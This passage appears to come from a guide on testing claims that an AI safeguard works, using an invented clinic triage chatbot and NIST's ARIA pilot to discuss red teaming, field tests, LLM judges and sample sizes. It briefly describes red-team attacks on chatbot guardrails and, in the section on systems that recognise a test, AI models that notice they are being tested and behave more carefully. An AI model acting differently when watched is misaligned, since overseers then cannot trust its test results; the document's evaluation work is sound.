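Fixed prompts cover only the messages somebody thought of beforehand. A provider who writes both the phrase list and the test messages will tend to overlook the same callers in both. A script also cannot respond to the chatbot. If the chatbot asks how long the pain has lasted, the next scripted message may be about something else. Several of ARIA's meal prompts begin with phrases such as "Actually, this is what I meant", which make sense only if the previous answer did not address the user's request.

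Published prompts also become less useful, because a model may have seen them or very similar ones during training. According to the design document, this can produce erroneously high results. The invented provider should therefore hide some of its test calls from anyone who works on the model or the phrase list.

### Attackers

Red teamers look for messages that the script's writers did not think to include. In ARIA's second level, people tried to break the guardrails, for example by getting the travel chatbot to give driving directions from San Diego to Honolulu. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), the non-profit Humane Intelligence ran the exercise online in September and October 2024, and any US resident aged 18 or over could enrol in the qualifying round.

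A successful attack proves that a failure is possible. Suppose a red teamer finds that the hypothetical chatbot stops asking about chest pain once a caller mentions being a nurse. The provider can now fix the fault, but it does not know how often real callers would trigger it, because red teamers choose their messages to cause failures. If 30 of 100 attacks succeed, 30% is the success rate of those attackers on that day, and the provider cannot compare it with the clinic's 2% limit.

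An unsuccessful red-teaming exercise is even harder to interpret, because the safeguard may be strong or the attackers may have been unskilled, bored or short of time. NIST therefore used a questionnaire to ask red teamers how many attacks they tried, how many worked, how much effort success took and whether a violation was obvious when it happened. Their answers at least let readers distinguish many serious attempts from a few half-hearted ones.

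Red-team exercises vary widely, as NIST's criticism of the term suggests. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of past exercises and of public comments to NIST, found no consensus on their scope, structure or assessment criteria. The exercises differed in the type of attacker they assumed, if any, in what they tested, and in how people used the results. The review accepts that red teaming can be valuable but argues that using it to answer every regulatory concern "verges on security theater". That criticism is fair where a provider offers a red-team exercise as proof of safety, but red teaming is still useful for finding faults before callers do.

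More structured instructions help red teamers cover more topics. In *STAR* (2024), 225 red teamers produced 8,360 dialogues with a proprietary model, averaging about 16 turns each. A program generated each person's instructions by drawing random values for up to five parameters, so the organisers could spread the attacks over many topics instead of everyone trying the same popular tricks. But the design document notes that adversarial testing alone cannot give a complete picture of a system's risks, and it cannot show the system's benefits.

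### Ordinary users

For the third level, field testing, NIST asked people to use the chatbots as they normally would. Testers began with a free session on any topic they liked. They then planned a meal or a trip, or asked about a TV series of their choice, and kept going until they felt they had what they needed. Afterwards they rated the information's helpfulness and accuracy on seven-point scales, and said how likely they were to cook the meal, take the trip or watch the series.

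In a field test, ordinary users ask vague questions, make typing errors and change their minds in ways that neither a script nor an attacker would. The test also shows how they interpret the answers. In the invented clinic example, a tester who reads "monitor your symptoms and seek care if they worsen" might conclude that she can go to bed, even though the nurse who approved the wording meant something more urgent.

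The ratings are limited because a tester can be satisfied with a wrong answer, particularly one she cannot check, and a tester who says she would take a trip may not take it. ARIA's field tests also do not count as real-world conditions testing as the European draft standard defines it, because NIST gave people tasks to carry out.

Serious failures can be too rare for a field test to catch. If the hypothetical chatbot mishandles one urgent call in fifty, a test in which 20 volunteers make one call each will most likely produce no failures. Red teaming and fixed prompts find such failures more efficiently because testers can concentrate on the dangerous cases.

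### Deciding whether a guardrail failed

People then have to read and annotate the dialogues. In ARIA, seven trained annotators made 1,582 annotations across 508 dialogues. NIST did not tell them which kind of test each dialogue came from, although according to the design document, an attack is often easy to recognise.

The annotators found it hard to judge whether a chatbot had revealed a plot twist. NIST gives two sets of counts for guardrail violations, from before and after calibration. In calibration, according to the design document, annotators discuss difficult cases and try to settle their differences by consensus.

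| Annotators' decision | Before calibration | After calibration |
|---|---|---|
| Violation | 185 | 49 |
| No violation | 445 | 218 |
| Unable to determine | 111 | – |
| No determination, because of the answer to an earlier question | 223 | – |

Among the clear answers, the share of violations fell from 29% to 18%. This drop shows that a reported violation rate can depend heavily on how evaluators handle doubtful cases. An evaluator could also make a system look better by counting the 111 answers of "unable to determine" as passes without reporting it. The drop does not measure how many annotators changed their minds, because the two columns cover different numbers of decisions.

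Evaluators handle disagreement between annotators in different ways. ARIA's design calls for consensus where annotators can reach it, and otherwise for recording their differing answers without a majority vote, so that there is a record of which cases were contentious. In *STAR*, two annotators rated each dialogue on a four-point scale. If their ratings were two or more points apart, a third person read both annotators' reasons and decided. Using an arbitrator gives the provider a single number. *STAR* also matched annotators to the subject, so medical professionals judged the dialogues about medical rules.

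The invented clinic needs that record. Suppose two nurses read 500 test calls. They agree that 80 are urgent and disagree about another 40. The system tells 1 of the 80 and 9 of the 40 to wait. Its miss rate is 1.25% if the clinic counts only the agreed cases, and 8.3% if it counts every case that either nurse thought urgent. A provider who reports only the first figure leaves out the hard cases, callers with unclear symptoms, which a triage line most needs to get right.

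### ARIA's example scores

NIST combined the annotators' labels and the testers' answers into scores from 0 to 10 (worst). It published example scores for three applications, each in one scenario. These scores cover only "validity and reliability", roughly whether the application did its job dependably. Application A was a proprietary language model, B an open-source model with guardrails against spoilers, and C an open-source model that its developer had trained further. The lower half of the table shows the annotators' ratings for guardrail violations, which are one part of the scores.

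| | A: Pathfinder | B: TV Spoilers | C: Meal Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompts | 0.72 | 2.29 | 6.30 |
| Red teaming | 2.88 | 3.55 | 3.39 |
| Field test | 2.36 | 4.29 | 2.80 |
| **Overall score** | **2.88** | **4.29** | **6.30** |
| Guardrail violations, fixed prompts | 3.00 | 5.00 | 5.33 |
| Guardrail violations, red teaming | 3.87 | 5.40 | 4.24 |
| Guardrail violations, field test | 3.42 | 3.26 | 2.50 |

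*Branching Out* (Greenberg, Hall and colleagues, 2025) sets out the scoring method, and the printed scores follow from it. For Application C with fixed prompts, the annotators' results on five questions were 9.00, 7.00, 5.33, 4.24 and 5.95, with a mean of 6.30. Where testers also filled in a questionnaire, the score for that kind of test is the mean of the annotators' and testers' parts. The overall score is the highest of the scores for the three kinds of test.

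NIST made an exception for the field testers' own answers, taking the median (the middle value) instead of the mean. This changes the overall score for Application B, whose field testers' results on five questions were 5.00, 5.00, 5.00, 1.67 and 0. The median is 5.00 and the mean is 3.33. With the median, the field-test score is 4.29 and decides the overall result. With the mean, it would have been 3.46, and red teaming would have decided the result, giving an overall score of 3.55. Neither choice is wrong, but a provider allowed to choose after seeing the results could pick the score it preferred.

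Application B's overall score worsened from 2.29 to 4.29, but the component scores do not suggest that its guardrail worked in the laboratory and failed with ordinary people. Field testers rated B poorly for being unhelpful, incomplete and dissatisfying, while their score for seeing spoilers was 0, the best possible. The annotators' score for guardrail violations was also better in the field test (3.26) than with fixed prompts (5.00). Anyone using the overall score to judge the spoiler guardrail as a mitigation would therefore have concluded that it did worse in the field, when these scores suggest it did better.

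The order is reversed for Application C, which scored 6.30 with fixed prompts and 2.80 in the field test. Greenberg and colleagues suggest that users may have missed problems that annotators spotted, that the application may handle single automated messages badly, or that the test prompts may not resemble the way people plan meals. They add that the high scores came from small samples. Because the overall score is the highest of the three, C's was based on a handful of scripted messages about hamburgers.

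Taking the highest score prevents a strength in one kind of test from hiding a weakness in another. But it also favours results that chance has pushed up, and chance affects the smallest sample most. Greenberg and colleagues drew on 19 field testers, 51 red teamers and 196 annotated sessions. Their scores come without an estimate of statistical uncertainty, so it is unclear whether the gap between 3.55 and 4.29 would appear again in a second round with different people.

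The scores for superfluous content, which the table above omits, are somewhat suspicious. Annotators' scores came to 4.69 for all three applications in red teaming, and to 7.41 or 7.42 in the field tests. Three chatbots doing different jobs are unlikely to be that similar. These scores may reflect how NIST processed the labels more than what the chatbots wrote, and they raised each chatbot's overall field-test score.

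NIST also waited until testing was over to match its questions to the quality it wanted to measure, and it plans to build this step into the design of future evaluations. Matching them afterwards is reasonable in a pilot meant to try out methods, but in a test of a mitigation claim it would let the evaluator choose the measures after seeing the answers.

NIST warns that comparing the three applications is not meaningful because each did a different task. The *ARIA Program Overview* rules out using ARIA for oversight or certification, and the draft plan barred participants from advertising their involvement or making performance claims. A supplier who cites a low ARIA score as proof of safety is therefore misusing it. The pilot is valuable for its breakdown, which lets a reader trace the 4.29 back to a group of dissatisfied testers.

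Other organisations can now plan similar evaluations of AI applications using NIST's *ARIA Evaluation Planning Manual*, published on 18 September 2026, which outlines the components. Judging by the pilot, a provider testing a mitigation claim would also do well to report the safeguard's own failures separately from general satisfaction and to write down the scoring rule before the first dialogue.

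### A model that knows the answer and users who don't get it

ARIA was too small to show how far results from tests with and without people can diverge. A much larger experiment showed this for medical advice, which is also the invented clinic's business. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the United Kingdom written medical scenarios from a set of ten. They randomly assigned people to use one of three language models or, in the control group, whatever source they would normally use at home. Participants had to name conditions that could explain the symptoms and decide what to do, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance.

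The models identified relevant conditions in 94.9% of cases when the researchers gave them the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and they were no better than the control group at identifying conditions or deciding what to do.

The random assignment makes this persuasive, because the groups differed only by chance and by the tool they used. If people had chosen whether to use a chatbot, those who did might have been worse at medical questions to begin with.

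Most of the loss happened in the conversation. Participants often left out important details because they did not know which ones were important. The models frequently mentioned a relevant condition, but alongside others, and participants did not always pick it out. A medical benchmark tests neither step, because someone with medical training writes a complete description for the model and a computer marks the answer.

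The provider in the clinic example could face the same problem. Even if its language model classifies 98% of written urgent cases correctly, it may not recognise urgency when a caller mentions only that she feels "a bit off", and she may not act when it tells her to get help. To test the claim about callers told to wait, the provider needs test calls in the callers' own words. A claim about callers who reach care in time would need evidence on what they did after the call.

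The experiment tested three models from 2024 (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) that are far behind current ones, so its percentages should not go into anyone's risk file as estimates for a 2026 system. A newer model may be better at asking for the missing detail, which a provider can test by repeating the experiment with that model. The experiment is also limited because participants were acting out a written case. Someone with real chest pain is more frightened and has more at stake, but also knows things about the pain that no scenario contains. Trials with real patients address this limitation, but they are riskier and cost more.

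Neither limit makes the benchmark reliable evidence, because the comparison used the same models and scenarios with and without people. A provider who thinks that better models have closed the gap still needs to test that.

### Simulated users

Tests with people are slow and expensive, so developers often have a language model play the user. The provider of the invented chatbot could write a brief ("You are 67, your jaw aches, you think it is your teeth") and run ten thousand simulated calls overnight. Unlike a script, a simulated caller can answer follow-up questions, and no one gets hurt if the chatbot gives bad advice.

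Bean and colleagues also ran their test with language models playing the patients. These simulated patients did better than the human participants, and their results did not predict where people would fail. This is probably because a model given a brief has the facts in front of it and tends to state them clearly. It does not forget to mention the jaw pain, feel embarrassed or hang up, so the simulation removed much of the difficulty that the test was supposed to measure.

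Developers can make simulated callers more realistic by instructing them to hold back symptoms or misunderstand advice, but this helps only if the instructions match what real callers do. The invented provider could compare simulated calls with a sample of recorded ones, looking at how many symptoms callers mention at the start, how often they contradict themselves and when they give up. A stricter check is to run the same cases with a modest number of people and see whether both groups run into the same failures. Until the simulation has passed such a check for this service, it is best used to find faults, much like an automated red team, because its miss rate may not apply to real callers.

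### Replaying recorded conversations

Testers can use recorded conversations instead of inventing realistic users. They take a conversation someone had with an earlier version of the system, cut it off before one of the system's replies, and have the new version write that reply. Annotators then judge the new reply. OpenAI has used this approach under the name "production evaluations".

The recorded messages contain the gaps and odd phrasing of real callers, and their mix reflects actual use. If 3% of recorded callers describe heart symptoms as indigestion, about 3% of a random sample will too. The provider can therefore estimate how often a new release would go wrong among existing users, which red teaming cannot do. No caller receives the new replies, so the test puts nobody in danger, but the clinic still needs a lawful basis for using health conversations this way.

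Replay works well for one reply but much less well for a whole conversation. If the old chatbot asked, "Does the pain spread to your arm?" and the new version asks about breathing instead, the recording contains no answer to the new question. Continuing with the caller's recorded "yes" would make the conversation nonsensical, and having a language model supply the missing answer would turn the rest of the test into a simulation. A careful evaluator would score only the first new reply or report the simulated part separately.

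The recordings also cover only the old service and its users. Callers who gave up on the old chatbot within ten seconds left almost nothing to replay. If the invented clinic opens the line to a district where many people speak Portuguese, last year's calls will not show how well the chatbot works for those callers. A new service has no recordings, and calls to a human receptionist are only a rough substitute because people speak differently to a machine.

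### Systems that recognise a test

All of these methods assume that the system behaves in the test as it will in use. If the system or its operator recognizes the test and acts differently because of it, even an accurate measurement can be useless for predicting how the system behaves in ordinary use.

The best-known case comes from the car industry. Regulators used to measure a car's exhaust in a laboratory, running it on rollers through a speed pattern that manufacturers knew in advance. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency accused Volkswagen of fitting diesel cars with software that detected this test from signs such as steering wheel position and speed. The software turned the emission controls fully on for the test, but on the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides.

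Repeating the laboratory test would have produced the same low emissions reading every time. Researchers at West Virginia University found the discrepancy by putting portable instruments in cars and driving them on ordinary roads, where two Volkswagen models emitted many times the limit. Traffic, hills and weather made these measurements less controlled and noisier than the laboratory's, but they were better evidence about air pollution.

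The European Union had already begun to prepare on-road tests before the scandal broke. Since September 2017, new car models have had to pass both a laboratory test and a test on public roads with portable measuring equipment on board. Keeping both makes sense because other people can repeat the laboratory results, and the road test shows whether those results hold outside the laboratory. The EU at first let cars emit 2.1 times the laboratory limit for nitrogen oxides on the road, to allow for the extra variation in road measurements and for the industry's starting point. A provider that tests an AI system both in the laboratory and in real use will need a similar rule, written in advance, for how much worse the result in real use may be before the laboratory result no longer counts.

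Some AI models have written in their reasoning during a task that they might be being tested. If such a model behaves more carefully as a result, its test results will overstate how safe it is in use.

A test can also lose its value without deception like Volkswagen's. The staff of the invented clinic might know that test calls come from one phone number and answer those faster. Test callers may also be more orderly than real callers, always giving an age, a symptom and a duration in that order.

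The clinic can make its tests harder to spot by placing test calls through the public number at random hours, having different people word them, and mixing in replayed messages from real callers. It should also compare the test with ordinary use on something it can measure in both. For example, nurses might judge that, among urgent calls the chatbot got wrong, the rule caught half in the test but only a tenth in the first month of service. In that case, either the real callers differ from the test callers or the system is treating them differently, and the provider would have to find out which before relying further on the test result.

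## How many cases a test needs and what its result supports

Suppose the system in the invented clinic treats test calls like any others, and the provider can draw urgent calls at random. The provider still has to decide how many to use. A "miss" is an urgent caller whom the system tells to wait, and the claim is that the system misses at most 2% of urgent callers.

### Passing with no misses, or with a few

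If the system misses a share p of urgent cases, and one case has no bearing on the next, it gets any single case right with probability 1 − p. It gets n cases right in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. For 95% confidence, a system exactly at the limit should have at most a 5% chance of such a run:

(1 − p)ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which gives n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(1 − p)

With p = 0.02, this is 2.996 divided by 0.0202, or 148.3, so the 2% claim needs at least 149 urgent cases even if the system misses none. Dividing 3 by the limit gives nearly the same answer and is easy to do mentally. For example, a limit of one in a thousand needs about 3,000 cases.

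All 149 cases must be urgent. If 5% of the clinic's calls are urgent, nurses have to go through about 2,980 calls to find that many.

The zero-miss test needs relatively few cases, but it fails many good systems. A system with a true miss rate of 1%, half the 2% limit, passes a 149-case test only about 22% of the time (0.99^149). A larger test can allow a few misses and still give a system at the limit only a 5% chance of passing. The table gives the chance of passing each of three such tests.

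| True miss rate | 149 cases, no misses | 526 cases, up to 5 misses | 972 cases, up to 12 misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 47% | 95% | over 99% |
| 1% | 22% | 57% | 82% |
| 1.5% | 11% | 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 5% | 5% | 5% |

A pass means the same in all three columns, but the meaning of a failure varies. Even quite a good system can be expected to miss one case in 149, so a single miss is weak evidence against the claim. A test's power is the chance that it will support a claim that is true, and statisticians often aim for 80% by convention. A provider who expects a true miss rate of about 1% should therefore plan for nearly 1,000 urgent cases, or about 19,400 calls. If that is too many, the provider can accept a high chance of an unresolved result, build a better system, or make a weaker claim.

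### Showing that the safeguard lowers the rate

The comparative claim, that the warning rule cuts the miss rate from 4% to 2%, needs more cases because chance affects both rates. When different callers get each version, the usual approximation for the number of cases in each group is:

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% risk of finding a difference where there is none, and the 0.84 to 80% power. Software such as *evalci* (2026), a library for comparing language models, does this kind of calculation automatically. For the invented clinic, the formula gives 7.85 × 0.058 / 0.0004, or about 1,140 urgent cases per group. If 5% of calls are urgent, that is about 22,800 calls per group. Detecting a smaller improvement takes many more cases, because the formula divides by the square of the difference. A fall from 4% to 3%, for example, takes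 about 5,300 urgent cases per group to detect.

Even with 1,140 cases per group, observed miss rates of exactly 4% and 2% would give a 95% range for the difference of about 0.6 to 3.4 percentage points. The provider could say that the rule lowers the miss rate, but not that it halves it.

Replaying the same recorded calls with the rule on and off requires far fewer cases. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) recommends analysing the difference on each question whenever two systems answer the same ones, because this removes the variation that comes from some questions being harder than others, which is much of the total. The same holds for calls. The language model's replies vary from run to run, so some cases would change between the two replays even if the rule did nothing, but those changes would be equally likely to go in either direction. If six cases changed, all six would go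 from a miss to a correct referral by chance only once in 64 tests. If the rule turns 2% of urgent cases from misses into referrals and little else changes, about 400 urgent cases give an 80% chance of seeing at least six such changes. A live caller can't be replayed, so a trial in live use usually needs the larger number.

### Cases that resemble each other

All these numbers are valid only if the cases are independent. Suppose the provider collects test calls from several clinics. One clinic serves many older people who play down their symptoms, and another has a bad phone line. If the system misses one urgent caller at either clinic, it is more likely to miss the next one there, so 50 cases from one clinic provide less information than 50 cases from 50 clinics.

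Survey statisticians correct for this with the design effect, a formula that *GYROval* (2026), a benchmark of cultural values in language models, attributes to Kish:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × r

Here m is the number of cases per site, and r is the correlation between cases at the same site, from 0 (no resemblance) to 1 (all the same). The provider multiplies the sample size by the design effect. A correlation of 0.02 is too small to notice by reading transcripts, but with 50 cases per site it gives a design effect of 1.98, which nearly doubles the required sample. The 149 cases become about 295, and the 1,140 per group become about 2,260.

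Sampling more sites, with fewer cases from each, helps more than adding cases from the same sites. With ten cases per site, the design effect falls to 1.18 and the comparison needs about 1,345 cases per group. The provider also needs enough sites to estimate the correlation between cases from the same site. *GYROval* gives about 50 clusters as a standard minimum. With 11 to 20 clusters, tests that should produce false positives 5% of the time produce them 8% to 12% of the time.

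Ignoring the correction can make the standard error, a measure of how far chance could move the average score, much too small. Miller measured the effect on DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages. The standard error was about three times as large once he allowed for questions sharing a passage, so the test was only about as precise as one with 1,000 independent questions.

Running the same call several times creates the same problem. Ten runs of 149 calls are still 149 cases, because all ten runs of a call use the same caller's words. Repetition averages out the model's randomness, but in Miller's worked example even unlimited repetition removes at most two-thirds of the variance. He recommends averaging the runs for each question and treating each average as one observation.

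### When the scorer makes mistakes

The counts so far also assume that somebody has labelled every case correctly. Reading transcripts takes nurses a long time, so a provider may have a language model judge them instead. In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) show that the raw share of cases a judge marks as correct is generally biased, and can be too high or too low.

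Two numbers describe a judge's errors. For the invented clinic, sensitivity is the share of real misses that the judge flags, and specificity is the share of acceptable replies that it leaves unflagged. The share it flags is then:

flagged share = sensitivity × miss rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − miss rate)

Suppose the provider tests 1,000 urgent cases and will pass the system if it has no more than 12 misses. The system has 10, so it should pass. The judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, so it flags 9 of the 10 misses but also about 20 of the 990 acceptable replies. The provider therefore reports about 29 misses, and the system fails.

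A lenient judge can produce the opposite result. If a worse system misses 30 cases, and the judge catches only 12 of those misses and raises no false alarms, the system passes. Nurses can also make both kinds of error.

False alarms matter here because misses are rare. In *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, Ghafouri (2026) inserted single errors, such as a tenfold overdose or a skipped laboratory check, into correct records of AI agents working with patient data. Six openly available models then judged 416 faulty records and their correct originals. Ghafouri calculated that only 25% of the best judge's warnings would be real if 1% of records contained an error, and 63% if 5% did. When the judges were given only the agent's final answer, they flagged 56% of the correct records and could not detect errors that left the answer unchanged. A judge for the invented clinic should therefore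 be given the call log as well as the chatbot's words, because "I'm putting you through" doesn't show that a nurse picked up.

If the provider knows the judge's error rates, it can reverse the formula:

corrected miss rate = (flagged share − false-alarm rate) / (sensitivity − false-alarm rate)

The false-alarm rate is 1 minus the specificity. In the example with 29 flags, this gives (0.029 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02), or about 1%, which is right. But the provider has to estimate those error rates from human-labelled cases. If nurses check 200 acceptable replies and the judge has wrongly flagged 4 of them, the true false-alarm rate could be anywhere from about 0.5% to 5%. The corrected miss rate could then be zero or above 2.5%, so the claim is unresolved. Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. In one of their examples, with a poorer judge and an unlimited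 number of test cases, it takes about 200 human-labelled cases to get an interval narrower than ten percentage points. An interval of about ten points is far too wide for a 2% limit. For a test of 1,000 urgent cases, it may be simplest to have nurses read all 1,000.

Judge error also affects estimates of how well a safeguard works. Afrasyab (2026), in *Judge-dependent safety gains and model-specific helpfulness costs of evidence-sufficiency prompting*, tested a prompt that tells medical chatbots to list missing information and not to give a firm diagnosis without it. When the main judge, GPT-5.4-nano, rated the answers, the prompt cut unsafe overconfident answers from 49.3% to 24.7%, a reduction of 24.6 points. With Claude Sonnet 5 as the judge, the reduction was only 13.1 points. Three physicians reviewed samples of the answers, and against their labels the main judge had 100% sensitivity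 but only 55% specificity.

Those two figures could not be used to correct the main result. A judge that catches every unsafe answer and wrongly flags 45% of acceptable ones would flag at least 45% of any set of answers, but this judge flagged only 24.7% of those given under the new prompt. It must have wrongly flagged a smaller share of acceptable answers there than among the answers the physicians reviewed. A provider therefore has to measure a judge's errors on a random sample of the cases it wants to score, not on a selection of difficult ones.

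The direction of the error is hard to predict. In another experiment, *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (Afrasyab, 2026) compared four AI judges with two independent clinicians on how well a chatbot handled missing information in 50 answers. The judges approved of 66% to 84% of the answers, while the stricter clinician approved of 52%, so the judges were too lenient by that clinician's standard. The other clinician approved of 70%, which left the human benchmark uncertain by 18 points. Judges also tended to favour models from their own provider, which is a reason to choose a judge from a different company.

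In a comparison, the judge's mistakes do not cancel out if they differ between the two systems. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, corrected the scores of two models on biology questions by applying one set of error rates to both. The judges were much better at marking one model's answers than the other's, and in one comparison the correction put the wrong model ahead with apparent confidence. The invented provider should therefore check the judge separately on calls with the warning rule on and calls with it off.

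### Many tests, repeated looks and subgroups

A 5% risk of a false pass applies to one test. Suppose the provider tests ten versions of the phrase list, each on its own sample, and each version has a true miss rate of exactly 2%. The chance that at least one passes is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. If the provider reports only a version that passed, the reader sees an ordinary pass at 95% confidence.

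Holm's method corrects for this. The provider ranks the results by how improbable each would be if the system were at the limit, starting with the least probable. The first result's probability must be no more than 5% divided by the number of tests, the second's no more than 5% divided by one less than that number, and so on until a result fails. With ten tests, the first threshold is 0.5%, and a version with no misses would need 263 urgent cases instead of 149 to meet it. The Benjamini-Hochberg procedure is less strict and limits the expected share of false findings among those reported. *evalci* applies either correction to every pair of models it compares, so users cannot correct only for the comparisons they choose to show.

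Neither method helps if the provider hides some of the tests, so the provider should state in the plan which comparison will decide whether the claim holds. Ghafouri named the planned tests, applied Holm's correction to four of them and labelled two others exploratory. One of the planned predictions was that the judges would be better at spotting missing steps than wrong values. The result was the reverse, which readers can see because the paper includes the prediction.

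Checking the results as they come in has a similar effect. Suppose the provider checks the results after 149, 526 and 972 urgent cases, applies the matching column of the table above each time, and stops at the first pass. A system with a true miss rate of 2% then passes about 11% of the time, more than double the intended risk. The provider can avoid this by checking only once or by using a stricter threshold at each check. The provider can always stop early if the system is doing badly, since that cannot produce a false pass. In a test with real callers, stopping early may be necessary.

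Subgroups need their own samples. If 10% of the invented clinic's urgent callers speak little English, 149 urgent cases will include about 15 of them. Zero misses in 15 cases is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 18%. To support the 2% limit for this group alone, the test needs 149 urgent cases from it, which means going through nearly 30,000 ordinary calls or deliberately collecting more urgent cases from these callers.

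A claim that every group is below the limit does not need Holm's correction, because the claim fails if any one group fails its test. But it is harder to support. If the clinic uses the zero-miss test for two groups, each with a true miss rate of 1%, the chance that both pass is only 5%. If the provider picks out a group after seeing the results, the claim about that group needs a correction for all the groups the provider could have picked.

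In Afrasyab's first experiment, the prompt reduced unsafe overconfidence by 43.0 points for Claude Opus 4.8 but only 6.3 for Grok 4.3, whose rate was already low. For cases where no information was missing, the estimated reduction was 6.7 points, with a range from −1.8 to 15.2. The test was too small to tell whether the prompt has an effect on such cases.

### Harms too rare to count before release

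The zero-miss formula also shows when testing by counting becomes impractical. Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied it to self-driving cars in *Driving to safety*. In 2013, human drivers in the United States had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A self-driving fleet would have to drive about 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its rate is no worse. A hundred cars running day and night at 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Google's test fleet, which later became Waymo, had driven about 1.3 million miles by the end of 2015.

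Those 275 million miles are enough only if the cars cause no deaths. Kalra and Paddock also calculated how many miles it would take to show that cars with a death rate 20% below the human rate are safer. A test would need about 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement, and 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance. More common events can be tested with far fewer miles. About 3.9 million miles without a reported injury would show that a fleet's injury rate is no worse than the human rate.

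They called these figures optimistic because they had assumed a fixed, known human rate, although that rate had fallen from 1.73 in 1994. A company can collect data from hundreds of millions of miles once its cars carry passengers, but that data comes too late to inform the decision to release the cars.

The invented clinic has the same problem measuring deaths. To show that bad advice causes at most one death per 100,000 urgent calls, it would need about 300,000 urgent calls without such a death. At 1,000 urgent calls a year, that would take 300 years, so it is more practical to count callers who were told to wait than to count deaths.

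A contributor to a system-safety mailing list objects in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* that no company would build a car without many precautions, so the useful question is how much test driving adds to the confidence those precautions already justify. This approach is more realistic and can reduce the amount of driving needed. But the contributor concedes that strong claims remain hard to prove and that the answer depends heavily on the starting confidence. A provider who uses this approach has to defend that starting confidence with other evidence, such as an analysis of the warning rule's code.

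### What NIST advises for AI benchmarks

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, February 2026) is NIST's main guidance on these statistics. It separates two quantities that evaluators often report as one. Benchmark accuracy is how well a system does on a fixed set of questions, and generalized accuracy is how well it would do on the larger population of similar questions. The range around generalized accuracy is wider because a different sample of questions would have given a different score. Two models can therefore differ clearly on the benchmark while the evidence is too weak to show a difference in general, according to *New Report*, NIST's summary of the guidance. The clinic's 2% claim is about future callers, so it should be reported with the wider range.

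Keller and colleagues also recommend considering generalized linear mixed models, which estimate each system's ability and each question's difficulty together. On data from 22 language models and three benchmarks, these statistical models often gave narrower uncertainty ranges than simple averages, but they require more assumptions about the data, some of which an evaluator can check. They also separate variation between questions from inconsistency on the same question. For example, a group of language models averaged about 83% on both word problems about tables and logic problems, but repeated attempts at the same question were more consistent on the table problems, while results varied less between questions on the logic problems.

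That distinction would help the invented provider. If the system misses the same few callers on every run, the provider should look at what those callers said. If the misses vary from run to run, testing each call once will not show which calls are at risk. However, a dozen misses give a mixed model little data, so the exact counts in the table above are a safer basis for the verdict.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces AI 800-2, a draft set of voluntary practices for choosing and running benchmarks and for analysing and reporting the results. NIST took comments on the draft until 31 March 2026. In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, published *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* for outside evaluators. It advises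 them to use power analysis to assess whether a test has enough items, and to check automated scoring against human judgements on a representative sample. It does not cover testing safeguards or interpreting results, so a provider claiming that a mitigation reduces risk can use its advice on method, but it gives no acceptance criterion.

### Cases from the wrong population

Every calculation above assumes that the test cases come from the population that the claim covers. If they do not, a larger sample makes the estimate more precise but does not correct its bias. Suppose the invented clinic's system misses 1% of urgent callers by day and 5% at night, and 40% of urgent calls come at night. The true miss rate is 2.6%, above the limit. The provider tests 10,000 urgent daytime calls and reports a miss rate of 1%, with a range from 0.8% to 1.2%, which excludes the true rate.

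When a colleague estimated that a million miles might be enough to compare crash rates, Thomas (2016) replied in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take* that the miles would count only if driven "under the same range and frequency of conditions" as those of human drivers. A million miles on dry motorways would provide little evidence about crash rates on icy side streets.

The provider can reduce this problem by drawing calls at random from the complete log for the period and comparing the sample with the log by hour, age, language and clinic. If it deliberately includes extra night calls, it has to weight them to match their real share of calls before reporting an overall rate. The mix of callers may still change after release.

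The way the provider finds urgent cases can also exclude the ones the chatbot missed. Going through thousands of calls to find a few hundred urgent ones is tedious, so the provider might look only among the calls that the chatbot passed to a nurse. The chatbot did not tell any of those callers to wait, so the provider would find plenty of urgent cases but no misses, however many calls it collected.

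## Trials in live use

A trial in live use draws its cases from the people the claim is about, whom a test before release can only approximate. It also exposes those people to the system, though a provider can increase that exposure gradually. In a shadow run, the system works on live cases but nobody uses its output. In a supervised pilot, people get the output while an expert watches. A staged release reaches a few sites at a time, and a randomised trial assigns access to the system at random. These methods are only roughly in order of exposure, because a randomised trial can involve fewer people than a staged release.

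### Shadow runs and supervised pilots

In a shadow run at the invented clinic, nurses keep answering the phone while the chatbot receives the same calls and writes advice that no caller hears. Other nurses, who see neither the first nurse's judgement nor the chatbot's, then decide which calls were urgent. Without this review, the clinic would have to treat every disagreement as the chatbot's mistake, even though the nurse is sometimes wrong.

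The main bias in a shadow run comes from the nurse asking the questions. When she asks whether the pain spreads to the jaw, the chatbot gets the answer without having to generate the question. This makes a system that is bad at asking questions look better than it is. A shadow run also doesn't show what callers would do with the chatbot's advice.

Nurses need to decide before they see the chatbot's output, so that their judgements stay independent. But the chatbot will sometimes flag a heart attack that the nurse took for indigestion, and the clinic can't leave that caller at home to keep the comparison clean. The plan could have a second nurse check every such disagreement within a few minutes. This barely weakens the evidence, because the clinic has already recorded both judgements.

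The run can end when it reaches the planned number of urgent calls, or as soon as the system can no longer pass. The test that allows five misses in 526 urgent cases can stop at the sixth miss.

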